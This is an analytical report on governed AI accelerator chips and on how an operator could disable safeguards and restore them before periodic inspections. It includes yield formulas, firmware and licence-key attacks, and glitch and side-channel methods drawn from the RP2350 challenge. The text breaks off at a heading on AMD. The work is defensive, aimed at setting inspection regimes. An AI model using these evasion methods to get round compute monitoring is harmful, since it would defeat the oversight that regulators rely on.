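# Reversible tampering with governed AI chips between inspections

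## Governed chips, their safeguards and what inspectors check

An AI accelerator is a processor built for neural-network arithmetic, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the most widely used are designed by the American company Nvidia. Each sits on a circuit board with fast memory, power supplies and a network connection, and developers of leading AI models link tens of thousands of them in data centres. Few companies can manufacture these chips, which makes the chips a natural target for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that outsiders can detect the sites and electricity that large training runs need, that states can withhold chips through export controls, and that a count of arithmetic operations roughly indicates what a model can do.

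Some rules of this kind already exist, but they rely on what developers report. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the figures developers report. One proposed remedy is to build the check into the hardware. A governed chip is an AI accelerator with a safeguard that its owner has agreed, or is legally required, to keep working. The safeguard is hardware or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device's components) that records, reports or limits what the chip does. Inspectors visit from time to time to confirm that nobody has disabled it.

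### What a safeguard does, and why an owner might disable it

The most ambitious safeguards count how much work a chip does. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, and a safeguard could compare their readings with a permitted maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest route against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari also describes a design by James Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

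Other safeguards report where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a query and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A licensing safeguard stops the chip when its authorisation lapses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches firmware that periodically needs a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, who would issue it only after auditors had seen evidence that recent use followed the rules.

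An owner may want to get rid of the safeguards to train a model larger than an agreement allows, for example, or to move chips to a country that is not allowed to buy them. The motive may also be more innocent, since safeguards can slow a chip down, raise false alarms or make it harder to repair, and an owner may fear that one contains a back door for a foreign government. Petrie and Aarne treat these complaints as design requirements. As a rough guess, they put the tolerable extra cost at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent where regulation demands it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. The innocent motives complicate inspection, because a disabled safeguard looks much the same whether its owner was hiding a training run or fixing a fault.

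### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers protect devices against tampering in several ways. A tamper-resistant device, like a safe, takes time, skill and equipment to get into. A tamper-evident device may be easy to get into, but doing so leaves a trace, like the broken foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A trace is any lasting record, whether physical, digital or outside the device, from which an inspector can tell that tampering took place. A tamper-responsive device detects the intrusion as it happens and reacts. Many payment terminals, for example, erase their secret keys when someone opens the case. One device can combine all of these protections.

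Petrie and Aarne build on the last two in their proposal for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. A flexHEG has a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the electronics from physical interference. The parties can update the rules if enough of them approve, and a developer can show that it complied without revealing how it builds its models. Manufacturers could integrate the parts into new accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones at the frontier. Retrofitting existing hardware would be quicker, but an attacker could detach the added components more easily.

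How strong the enclosure must be depends on the promise it supports. Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence suffices for a promise about the past, such as that a chip has done no more than a certain amount of computing since the last visit. If the enclosure is intact, the inspector has reason to believe the record inside. If it is broken, the inspector knows the record is worthless, and the owner has to explain the damage. The enclosure does not have to prevent tampering, as long as tampering with large numbers of devices cannot go unnoticed.

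A tamper-evident enclosure is not enough to enforce a promise about the future, such as an undertaking that the chip will never run without a licence. The owner could still cut the enclosure open next year, remove the guarantee processor and run the chip openly. The damage would be strong evidence of the breach, but only after the breach had succeeded. For promises of this sort, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get round the rules or extract the secret keys. Their licensing firmware, which stops a chip when its licence expires, is a weaker substitute. It needs no new hardware but relies on whatever physical security the chip already has.

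Tamper evidence therefore leaves much of the work to the inspector, who has to establish four things on a visit. The device must be the one on the register, not a decoy (a non-working or different device) or a spare (a genuine, untouched chip shown in place of an altered one). Its enclosure must be intact. Its firmware must be the approved version, which the chip can confirm by attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. Its record of use must have no gaps since the last visit. All but the last of these checks concern the chip's state on the day of the visit.

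### Covert and overt adversaries

Petrie and Aarne match the two kinds of enclosure to two kinds of opponent. An overt adversary breaks the rules openly and does not care about detection, so only a tamper response will hinder it. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. The second idea comes from cryptography, where Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalised it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). They studied protocols that do not make cheating impossible but do guarantee a certain chance of catching it. Carried over to inspections, the condition for deterrence is

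p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost to the cheater of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. If exposure would cost an operator twenty times what it stands to gain, any chance of detection above 5 per cent is enough.

A covert adversary is far easier to guard against than an overt one, because inspectors can deter it by checking a small sample of its chips. Suppose an operator has altered 100 of its 10,000 governed chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random, or 3 per cent of the fleet. If every altered chip bears a visible trace, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one.

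The cost term C is smaller than it appears until an inspection regime has an agreed way to decide whether an anomaly is a hardware fault or a violation. Hardware can fail without tampering, and an operator who can plausibly blame a broken seal or a gap in a log on a fault will expect a milder penalty. Treating every anomaly as a violation would not solve this, because the false alarms would soon cause an agreement to collapse.

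Reversible tampering can be undone so that the next inspection finds no trace, which lowers the other term, the chance of detection. In the example above, if the operator restores all 100 chips before the inspectors arrive, the fleet contains no altered chips, and the chance of finding one is zero whether the inspectors examine 300 or all 10,000. Even a severe penalty C does not help in that case, because the expected penalty is also zero. The operator can still be caught if the inspectors come early, the restoration is botched, or somebody outside kept a record. Restoration takes time and effort and provides only concealment, so it is useless to an overt adversary and worthwhile only for an operator that needs to pass the next inspection.

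### Whether tamper evidence is enough

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot physically prevent diversion, but it aims to detect it soon enough for others to act and to deter it through the risk of discovery. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. Tamper-proofing looks hopeless against nation states, because a state with its own chip laboratories can probably defeat any enclosure, given enough time.

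The opposing view in 2026 also holds that no one can give full assurance against a highly capable opponent, but it concludes that no one can then be sure such an opponent will leave a trace. A state can buy copies of the protected device, practise on them in private, and use on the real installation only those methods that have worked every time. On this view, seals and physically unclonable functions (PUFs, circuits or materials whose random manufacturing variation yields an identity that is hard to copy) are useful layers but not enough on their own, so cameras, sensors and perhaps guards vetted by both sides must monitor the hardware for as long as it is in service.

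The nuclear precedent supports Ansari less than it appears to, because IAEA inspectors do not depend on seals alone. They also use cameras, and they weigh and measure the material. Measurement exposes diverted uranium because the amount left no longer matches the records. It has no good counterpart for chips, because a chip that someone has misused and restored is still in its rack, and only computing time is gone. Tamper evidence may well be an adequate standard against a commercial operator with much to lose and no laboratory. Against a state, it is adequate only if the traces survive a skilled attempt to remove them, which is an engineering question that no analogy can settle.

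### What exists in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which is still a bill, is the closest thing to a legal duty in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment is likely, though the final wording could differ from the committee's.

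The bill is meant to catch smuggling and would not measure what a chip computes. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the mechanisms that the Commerce Department might require of exporters. The attestations are a company's assurances, not signed statements from a device, so an exporter could conceivably satisfy the law with no safeguard on the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text's phrase "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and objects that nothing in the text requires inspectors to come at random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal experience, but the quoted wording supports the objection.

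Rehman also quotes a clause that would require the Commerce Department to issue a reporting rule within a year of enactment. The rule would cover cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including cases with evidence of tampering. It must allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair the chip security mechanism". Hardware breaks often enough that some such allowance is unavoidable, but it also gives an operator a lawful reason to have a safeguard out of action for a while and to restore it before the failure must be reported.

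Industry and legislators disagree about whether the tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the mandates, but he has nothing in writing.

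Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, young companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it cannot show whether someone has moved a chip to a nearby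 workshop and opened it. Fleet Intelligence is also software, which Petrie and Aarne consider less secure than firmware because an owner can easily modify or replace it.

Most of the rest has only been proposed. In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cited an estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne list the tamper-evident enclosure as future work. Rehman estimates that the enhanced mechanisms that the bill leaves to a later assessment might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Inspectors with a duty to check the integrity of safeguards on AI chips, and a fleet of chips with safeguards worth checking, both remain proposals.

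### A chip between two visits

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 governed chips under an international agreement, and inspectors visit every ninety days to check serial numbers, enclosures and logs. The day after a visit, a technician pulls one chip from its rack and disables the safeguard that counts its operations. For nearly three months, the chip helps train a model that the agreement forbids. The evening before the next visit, the technician restores the safeguard and returns the chip to its slot. The inspectors then find the right chip in the right place, with an intact enclosure, approved firmware and a plausible log. If no other evidence of the tampering remains, in the chip or outside it, it is unclear what the inspections prevent.

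## What an inspection interval limits when tampering can be undone

How much forbidden computing an operator gets from such a cycle depends on three lengths of time. The inspection interval, T, is the time between consecutive inspections. The tampering time, a, is how long the operator needs to disable the safeguard on the chips involved. The restoration time, r, is how long the operator needs to return those chips to a state that passes inspection.

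### A schedule that the operator knows

The simplest case is a fixed inspection schedule that the operator knows in advance. (Random visits change the calculation because the operator has to guess when to restore the chips.) This case also assumes that inspectors examine every chip, that their visit takes no time, and that the operator starts work as soon as they leave.

If the tampering leaves a trace, the next visit exposes it. The operator can use the altered chips for at most

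T − a

and can do so only once. A covert adversary that knew about the trace would not start at all. T − a is therefore a ceiling on what an operator can take if it is prepared to face the penalty, or wrongly believes that it has left no trace.

If the operator can undo the tampering, it has to stop early enough to restore the chips, and the time for illicit use falls to

T − a − r

This is less than a lasting trace would allow, but the operator gets it in every interval. After n intervals it has had n × (T − a − r), and nothing in the schedule limits n. Only an interval too short for the whole cycle rules this out:

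T ≤ a + r

Inspectors also need to know more when tampering is reversible than when it leaves a lasting trace. If there is a lasting trace, illicit use cannot exceed T even if tampering is instantaneous, so inspectors can be quite wrong about a and still have a guarantee. When tampering is reversible, the guarantee depends entirely on a and r, and inspectors who overestimate either may choose an interval that they think rules out tampering when it does not.

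### Ten thousand chips, inspected every ninety days

In a day, 10,000 H100-class chips can do roughly 3.5×10^23 useful operations, at about 4×10^14 per chip per second. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's peak speed as 1.98×10^15 operations a second on eight-bit integers, but the lower rate is a reasonable working figure for training. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles about half as fast, and chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

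Let T be 90 days, a 10 days and r 5 days. If the tampering leaves a trace, the operator can compute for 80 days and perform about 2.8×10^25 operations before the inspectors find out. If the operator can undo the tampering, it can compute for 75 days in each interval and perform about 2.6×10^25 operations, or roughly 10^26 a year. Shorter intervals give the following results, with a and r held constant and computing in units of 10^25 operations.

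| Inspection interval | Lasting trace: total before discovery | Reversible: days of use per interval | Reversible: total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.8 | 75 | 10.5 |
| 45 days | 1.2 | 30 | 8.4 |
| 30 days | 0.7 | 15 | 6.3 |
| 20 days | 0.3 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 15 days | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Inspecting more often does little at first to limit reversible tampering. Shortening the interval from 90 days to 45 doubles the number of visits but cuts the yearly total of illicit use by only a fifth. The operator loses a + r, or 15 days, in each interval of T days, so the share of time left for illicit use is 1 − (a + r)/T, which falls steeply only when T is close to 15 days. If tampering leaves a trace, the same halving of the interval cuts the total by more than half.

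Published training runs provide a check that does not depend on the assumed speed. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s and recorded 54 days of the run, or 864,000 chip-days. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips, over 56 days, or about 115,000 chip-days. The operator's fleet has 750,000 chip-days in one interval.

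These amounts are small beside the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 operations. To match it, the operator would need nearly five years of undetected cycles, or one year with a fleet of about 48,000 chips. Leading models have probably grown since. A speculative forum estimate, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the leading models of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 operations.

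The operator could train models a little behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, took 2.5×10^25 operations, which is about one interval's work. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4×10^25, which would take two intervals, and its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26, which would take six. The operator can spread a run over several intervals because developers routinely save a model's state and resume training later. The operator also keeps the finished model after undoing the tampering.

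Whether a hidden 10^26 operations a year matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. If it banned undeclared runs above 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's extra duties begin, the fleet would exceed the limit in 29 days. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed hidden fleet falls further behind each year. But Ansari describes how better algorithms reduce the computing needed for any given level of ability, so an amount that looks harmless when the parties sign an agreement may not stay harmless.

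### Time per chip and time per fleet

Ten days is the time needed to tamper with the whole fleet, and it is a poor guide to how long one chip takes. Suppose each chip takes four hours at a workstation with specialised tools, and the operator runs twenty workstations for twenty hours a day. Each workstation handles five chips a day, so the operator alters 100 chips a day. Altering all 10,000 chips takes 100 days, and restoring them takes another 100 if restoration is equally slow. If inspectors visit every 90 days, they return before the operator has finished altering the fleet.

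It can still alter part of the fleet. Let the workstations handle k chips a day, and let the operator alter N chips, put each to work as soon as it is ready and restore them in the same order. Every altered chip then has T − N/k days of illicit use, and the total is

N × (T − N/k) chip-days

If the same workstations both alter and restore the chips, the yield is highest when N = kT/2. At 100 chips a day, this means altering 4,500 chips in the first half of the interval and restoring them in the second, so that each works illicitly for 45 days. The yield is 202,500 chip-days, or about 7×10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the fleet's yield in the earlier example. If the training run cannot start until every chip is ready, the best number drops to 2,250 chips and the yield halves.

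Shortening the inspection interval reduces the yield more when the operator has limited workstations. The largest possible yield is kT²/4 chip-days per interval, so halving T cuts it to a quarter. With twice as many intervals, the yearly total falls by half, whereas it fell by a fifth when a and r were fixed at a total of 15 days.

For a single chip, though, a + r is only eight hours, so only a permanent presence would make it impossible to alter and restore one chip between visits. The interval does limit the number of chips, and how useful that is depends on the rule. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), breaking a rule on the development of models takes a large number of compromised chips, while even a few are enough to break rules on deployment, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or other later stages.

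The twenty workstations could alter 100 chips in a day, use them for 88 days and restore them in one more day. That gives about 3×10^23 operations, a little under 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training. An inspection interval short enough to prevent a large training run may therefore still leave plenty of time to strip the safety training from an existing model.

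Petrie and Aarne say that the scale of a physical attack depends on its success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. Ansari concludes that working on thousands of chips one at a time would make no economic sense, even for a state. That seems too strong if each chip takes four hours. Two hundred workstations would then alter the whole fleet in ten days and, if restoration took two hours a chip, restore it in five, matching the earlier example. A clandestine project with a billion dollars could spend several million on each workstation. The staff may be harder to hide than the money, since even twenty workstations running three shifts a day need about sixty technicians.

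Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees in tampering, for fear of whistleblowers, although they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state could draw on hundreds of specialists. Either would also have to account for any chips it broke. Meta had 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, and confirmed hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones, so a modest number of ruined chips might well pass for ordinary wear.

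Chip designers can make each chip take longer to tamper with. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims mainly to protect large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, against a billion-dollar project. Its design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Every block controls an essential piece of the chip's logic, so an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging that logic. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and disabling one takes a minute, disabling 5,000 takes 83 hours, and the twenty workstations finish fewer than five chips a day. The fleet would take them nearly six years, and even two hundred workstations would need about 200 days. Nobody has built a chip of this kind, but Ansari's conclusion would be much safer for one.

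### Methods that need no work on each chip

These calculations assume that somebody has to handle every chip, which a flaw in a safeguard's logic would make unnecessary. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state which found such a flaw could develop a way to exploit it across its entire fleet. Tampering would then take as long as the operator needed to reach all its chips over the data centre's network, and that time would hardly depend on whether there were a hundred or a hundred thousand. If tampering took a day and reversing it took another, the operator could use the tampered chips for 88 days out of every 90. Inspectors would have to come every two days to rule this out.

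Keys are a similar weak point. The security blocks stop working unless they receive fresh licences, which an outside authority signs with a secret key. Petrie notes that a thief who obtained the key could issue unlimited valid licences. The thousands of blocks on each chip would then add nothing to the tampering time, because each would accept the thief's licences as valid. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests varying the design of the chips, so that an attacker who defeated one design could attack only a fraction of the fleet.

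A state with influence over a factory could also have a back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacture. Ansari considers this a more serious danger from states than work on individual chips, since the back door spreads through a whole production run. The operator would have done the slow part before the first inspection, so a would be close to zero from the start.

The limits on workshop capacity therefore constrain some opponents much more than others, and weaker opponents are not always more constrained. Commercial firms are the weakest adversaries in Ansari's ranking, but their realistic attacks are mostly on firmware and licensing logic, and these are the attacks that scale. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check make a working attack of this kind harder to find, but do little to slow down an operator that has found one. An inspection interval based on hours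 of work per chip would address laboratory work on the hardware but might miss attacks on firmware and licensing.

### The second round

The tampering time a also falls with practice. The first time, it includes finding a method, building tools and training staff, which the operator does not have to repeat. Suppose this preparation takes 60 days, the tampering itself 10 and restoration 5. If inspectors visit every 75 days, the operator has no time for illicit use in the first interval, and the condition T ≤ a + r appears to hold. In the second interval, a falls from 70 days to 10, which leaves 60 days for illicit use.

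Even the first round may offer little protection, because the search need not take place on governed chips. An operator can study identical hardware from elsewhere, or keep a few registered chips running normally while engineers examine their firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* observes that the longer chips are in service, the longer adversaries have to look for a way round their security. Experience may shorten r as well. An operator that has passed one inspection has learned what the inspectors check, and next time it can leave in place any alteration they overlooked.

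The value of a in the formulas should therefore be the time a practised team needs once it has a working method. The months spent developing that method protect an agreement only until the research succeeds. Changing the safeguard can make the operator start again if the change breaks the method. Replacing firmware might break a method that relies on a firmware flaw, but it would not help much against a team that had learned to work on the circuit board.

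### Restoration that sometimes fails

So far, restoration has either worked perfectly or not at all. In practice it may leave a mark that inspectors sometimes notice. Let d be the chance that any one inspection finds a trace. If the chance is the same each time and independent of earlier visits, discovery takes 1/d inspections on average, and the expected illicit use before discovery is

(T − a − r)/d

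With the earlier values and a d of 10 per cent, the operator lasts ten inspections on average, or about two and a half years, and performs about 2.6×10^26 operations. It has about a 66 per cent chance of getting through four inspections, roughly a year, without discovery. With a d of 50 per cent, it lasts two inspections on average and performs about 5×10^25 operations, and its chance of getting through four inspections is 6 per cent.

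A small risk on each chip can add up to a large d. If restoration leaves a visible mark on a fraction q of the chips, and inspectors examine all N altered chips and recognise every mark, then

d = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If an operator alters 10,000 chips and botches restorations at a rate of one in 10,000, d is about 63 per cent. To bring d down to 10 per cent, the operator would have to botch no more than about one in 95,000. Few workshops can do delicate manual work that reliably, which is a better reason for confidence in inspections than the interval alone. The argument does not apply to a software attack, which may leave every chip in the same state and so give inspectors one chance to notice something instead of 10,000.

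The assumption that inspections are independent is also doubtful. If inspectors miss a mark because their instruments cannot detect it, they will miss it again next time. If a tampering method has a 50 per cent chance of leaving marks that each inspection has a 20 per cent chance of finding, and otherwise leaves none, the average d is still 10 per cent. But in half of all cases the inspectors never find anything, so the average time to discovery is infinite. Wear, by contrast, could raise d from round to round, because opening and closing the same device twenty times may leave marks that a single opening would not.

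A covert adversary will risk another round if the gain from one interval exceeds the expected penalty, d × C (the chance of discovery times the penalty for it). Shorter intervals help by reducing that gain. Suppose the penalty is twenty times what the operator gains from 75 days of use. With visits every 90 days, the operator gets those 75 days, and d has to exceed 5 per cent to deter it. With visits every 30 days, it gets only 15 days of use, so d has to exceed only 1 per cent if the penalty stays the same. An inspection schedule can therefore deter reversible tampering even when its intervals are much too long to rule tampering out, but only if restoration carries some risk of leaving a trace.

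### Safes rated in hours

American rules for storing secret documents have long combined a container that resists entry for a stated time with checks by a person. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for the federal government, set out the requirements in *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000). The specification sorts break-ins by the evidence they leave.

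| Kind of entry | Evidence left | Class 5 cabinet resists for | Class 6 cabinet resists for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Obvious in normal use | 10 man-minutes | No requirement |
| Covert | Hidden from users, detectable by a qualified inspector | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes |
| Surreptitious | Undetectable even by a qualified inspector | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours |

The GSA uses "covert" differently from the chip governance literature. Covert entry in the GSA's sense leaves a trace that an inspector can find, so it would be of no use to a covert adversary, who needs surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace. Forced entry suits an overt adversary, since the specification describes an attacker with "no concern over leaving evidence". The cabinets have to resist surreptitious entry for forty times as long as covert entry.

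The GSA did not always separate "covert" from "surreptitious" entry. In products made before October 1990, "surreptitious" included "covert", and the older classes had ratings of only 20 or 30 minutes for both together, according to *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a guide from the DoD Lock Program, which advises the American military on locks and safes. The specification has had later editions, the latest from February 2023 according to the program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)*, but the program still gives the same man-hours and man-minutes for Classes 5 and 6.

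The test method addresses some of the difficulties in estimating a. The General Services Administration gives testers time to study a cabinet and develop their methods before the test begins. Timing starts when they pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet, and excludes rest and safety precautions. They may try any number of methods, with at most two people working at once and no more than 150 pounds of tools. The cabinet fails if they get in even once within the rated time. The rating is therefore based on the work of a practised team with a plan, which is the right basis for the second and later rounds.

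The patrols come from a separate rule, *§ 2001.43 Storage* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Top Secret material in a GSA-approved container must also have an inspection every two hours by an employee with a security clearance, an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes, or layered protection of the surrounding area together with a lock that meets a particular standard. Secret material in an approved container or vault needs no extra control. In an open storage area, it needs either an inspection every four hours or an alarm with a response within 30 minutes.

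Neither document derives the two-hour patrol interval from the ratings, but the interval should be short enough to interrupt a surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace. Two burglars can put in four man-hours between patrols, a fifth of what such an entry should take. The interval is therefore shorter than the tampering time alone, and the condition T ≤ a + r holds with a wide margin. It does not hold for covert entry, which takes thirty man-minutes, so two people could finish in a quarter of an hour and leave before the next patrol. A passing employee would probably not notice the damage, so detecting it would depend on a qualified inspector. If someone competent eventually checks for such damage, visits need to be frequent enough only to interrupt the methods that leave no trace.

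Inspectors of governed chips have one advantage over a patrol guarding against burglars. A burglar needs only minutes with an open drawer to photograph its contents, so a patrol that comes slightly too late fails completely. A training run takes weeks, so if T exceeds a + r by a day, the operator gains only a day of computing, and the agreement may well survive that.

The comparison holds much less well in other respects. The burglar is an outsider who has to get past the building's staff, and the employee on patrol works for the owner of the secrets. The operator of governed chips owns the building, employs the guards and can work undisturbed until the inspectors come. Inspecting every two hours would require inspectors to live on the site. The ratings also apply to one cabinet at a time and assume two people with tools they can carry, whereas an operator can equip a laboratory and work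 on hundreds of chips at once.

No one has a comparable rating for a chip's enclosure either. Petrie and Aarne find it difficult to estimate what each additional device would cost a state that could defeat the best existing enclosures. Without a tested figure for how long a practised team needs to open and restore one chip, inspectors have no firm basis for choosing T. That figure would also need regular revision. The General Services Administration keeps testing cabinets after approval and removes a model from its list if someone develops a way to defeat it. An agreement on AI chips would need a similar power to shorten the interval or withdraw a chip from service when someone discovered a faster method. Operators of the affected chips would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

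## Fault injection and side-channel attacks that leave the chip unchanged

Researchers have no governed chip to test yet, but they have attacked ordinary server processors and small security chips. Some of their methods take less than an hour and require no cutting or drilling. Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip's voltage, clock, electromagnetic surroundings or exposure to light to make the chip miscompute a check. A side-channel attack infers secrets from a chip's power use, emissions or memory traffic. Both suit an operator that has to pass the next inspection, since neither needs to change the chip.

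### How the attacks work

Each circuit in a chip has to finish its part of a calculation before the next clock tick. If the supply voltage dips at the wrong moment, signals slow down and miss the tick. The chip may then store a wrong value or skip an instruction, perhaps the one that rejects firmware without a valid signature. An extra clock tick has the same effect. A pulse from a small coil held over the chip disrupts a limited area, and a laser can flip a single bit.

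The introductory survey *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates what each method costs and how often an attempt succeeds. The success rates come from separate experiments on different devices, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Equipment cost | Success per attempt | Access needed | Mark the access may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | $50 to $600 | 1.4% | Connection to the chip's power or clock lines | Solder or altered parts on the board |
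| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% | Coil close to the chip, no change to the board | Disturbed heat sink |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | Near 100% | Exposed silicon | Opened package |

A success rate of 1.4 per cent offers little protection if the attacker can restart the device and try again. Success would take about 70 attempts on average, or 12 minutes at one attempt every ten seconds. Finding the right moment and strength for the disturbance takes longer. Liu and colleagues cite clock glitches that worked every time on a device the experimenters had already studied closely.

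Side-channel attacks exploit slight variations in a chip's power use, timing and emissions that depend on the data it handles. Someone who records enough of these variations while the chip uses a secret key can often work out the key. Traffic between a processor and its separate memory chips can also leak information, even when the processor encrypts it. The chip may be unable to detect passive measurement, which produces only a copy of a secret.

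### The disturbance, the access and the result

The disturbance is the part of an attack least likely to leave a trace. It lasts a tiny fraction of a second, and a restart normally clears any wrong values it caused. Too strong a pulse can damage a chip, but a team that has practised on spare hardware will know what strength is safe.

Getting to the chip is more likely to leave marks. An AI accelerator sits under a large heat sink, which an attacker would probably have to remove before placing a coil or laser over the chip. Connecting equipment to the power lines may require soldering. But technicians also remove heat sinks and replace parts during legitimate repairs, so such marks show that someone had access but not what they did.

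The evidence left after an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Altered firmware stays in the device until somebody replaces it, so an inspector can find it if they can read the firmware without relying on the chip's own report. The operator can avoid detection by reinstalling the approved version before the inspection. Copying a key leaves nothing to find, because it does not alter the original.

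### Raspberry Pi's security challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, publicly tested the defences of its RP2350 microcontroller after launching it in August 2024. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. When nobody succeeded, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. All four attacks required physical access to the chip.

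Two entries used electrical glitches. Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the memory that holds the chip's security settings, so that the chip misread them and started with its debugging functions switched on. The stored settings never changed, so an inspector who read them afterwards would have found them in order. Marius Muench briefly lowered the supply voltage to make the chip skip one instruction and run unsigned code. He described several months of work with many dead ends, but an attacker would not need to repeat most of it on a second chip.

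The other two entries did visible damage. Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and aimed a laser at the back of the silicon, which made the chip check the signature of the wrong piece of data. The security firm IOActive imaged the permanent memory with a focused ion beam, a tool used in chip failure analysis, and recovered a combined value for each pair of neighbouring memory cells, but not the individual bits.

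An operator could not return a chip to its rack after dissecting it with an ion beam. Destructive imaging would still be worthwhile if every chip in the fleet held the same secret, since the operator could destroy one and report it as failed. If each chip has its own key, the operator loses a chip for every key it reads, and the missing chip is evidence of tampering unless a decoy replaces it.

Raspberry Pi also commissioned the security company Hextree to test the chip's glitch detectors, circuits that halt the chip when they detect abnormal voltage. At their highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough that an attack was still feasible "with some effort". Localised electromagnetic pulses did not trigger them. Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults in a row, and how much a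 laser attack costs.

Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, count five attacks that defeat the RP2350's start-up check, in addition to the ion-beam imaging. The RP2350 is a cheap controller, far simpler than an AI accelerator, so none of these attacks would transfer directly. But its designers had built in countermeasures against them, and larger systems often rely on a controller of this type to verify their other components. A guarantee processor beside an accelerator would do a similar job, and a state would have much more than $20,000 to gain from defeating it.

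Raspberry Pi has since released a revised version of the chip and launched a second challenge, this time to break encryption hardened against side-channel attacks. Nobody had won it when the company extended the deadline.

### Faults in AMD's secure processor

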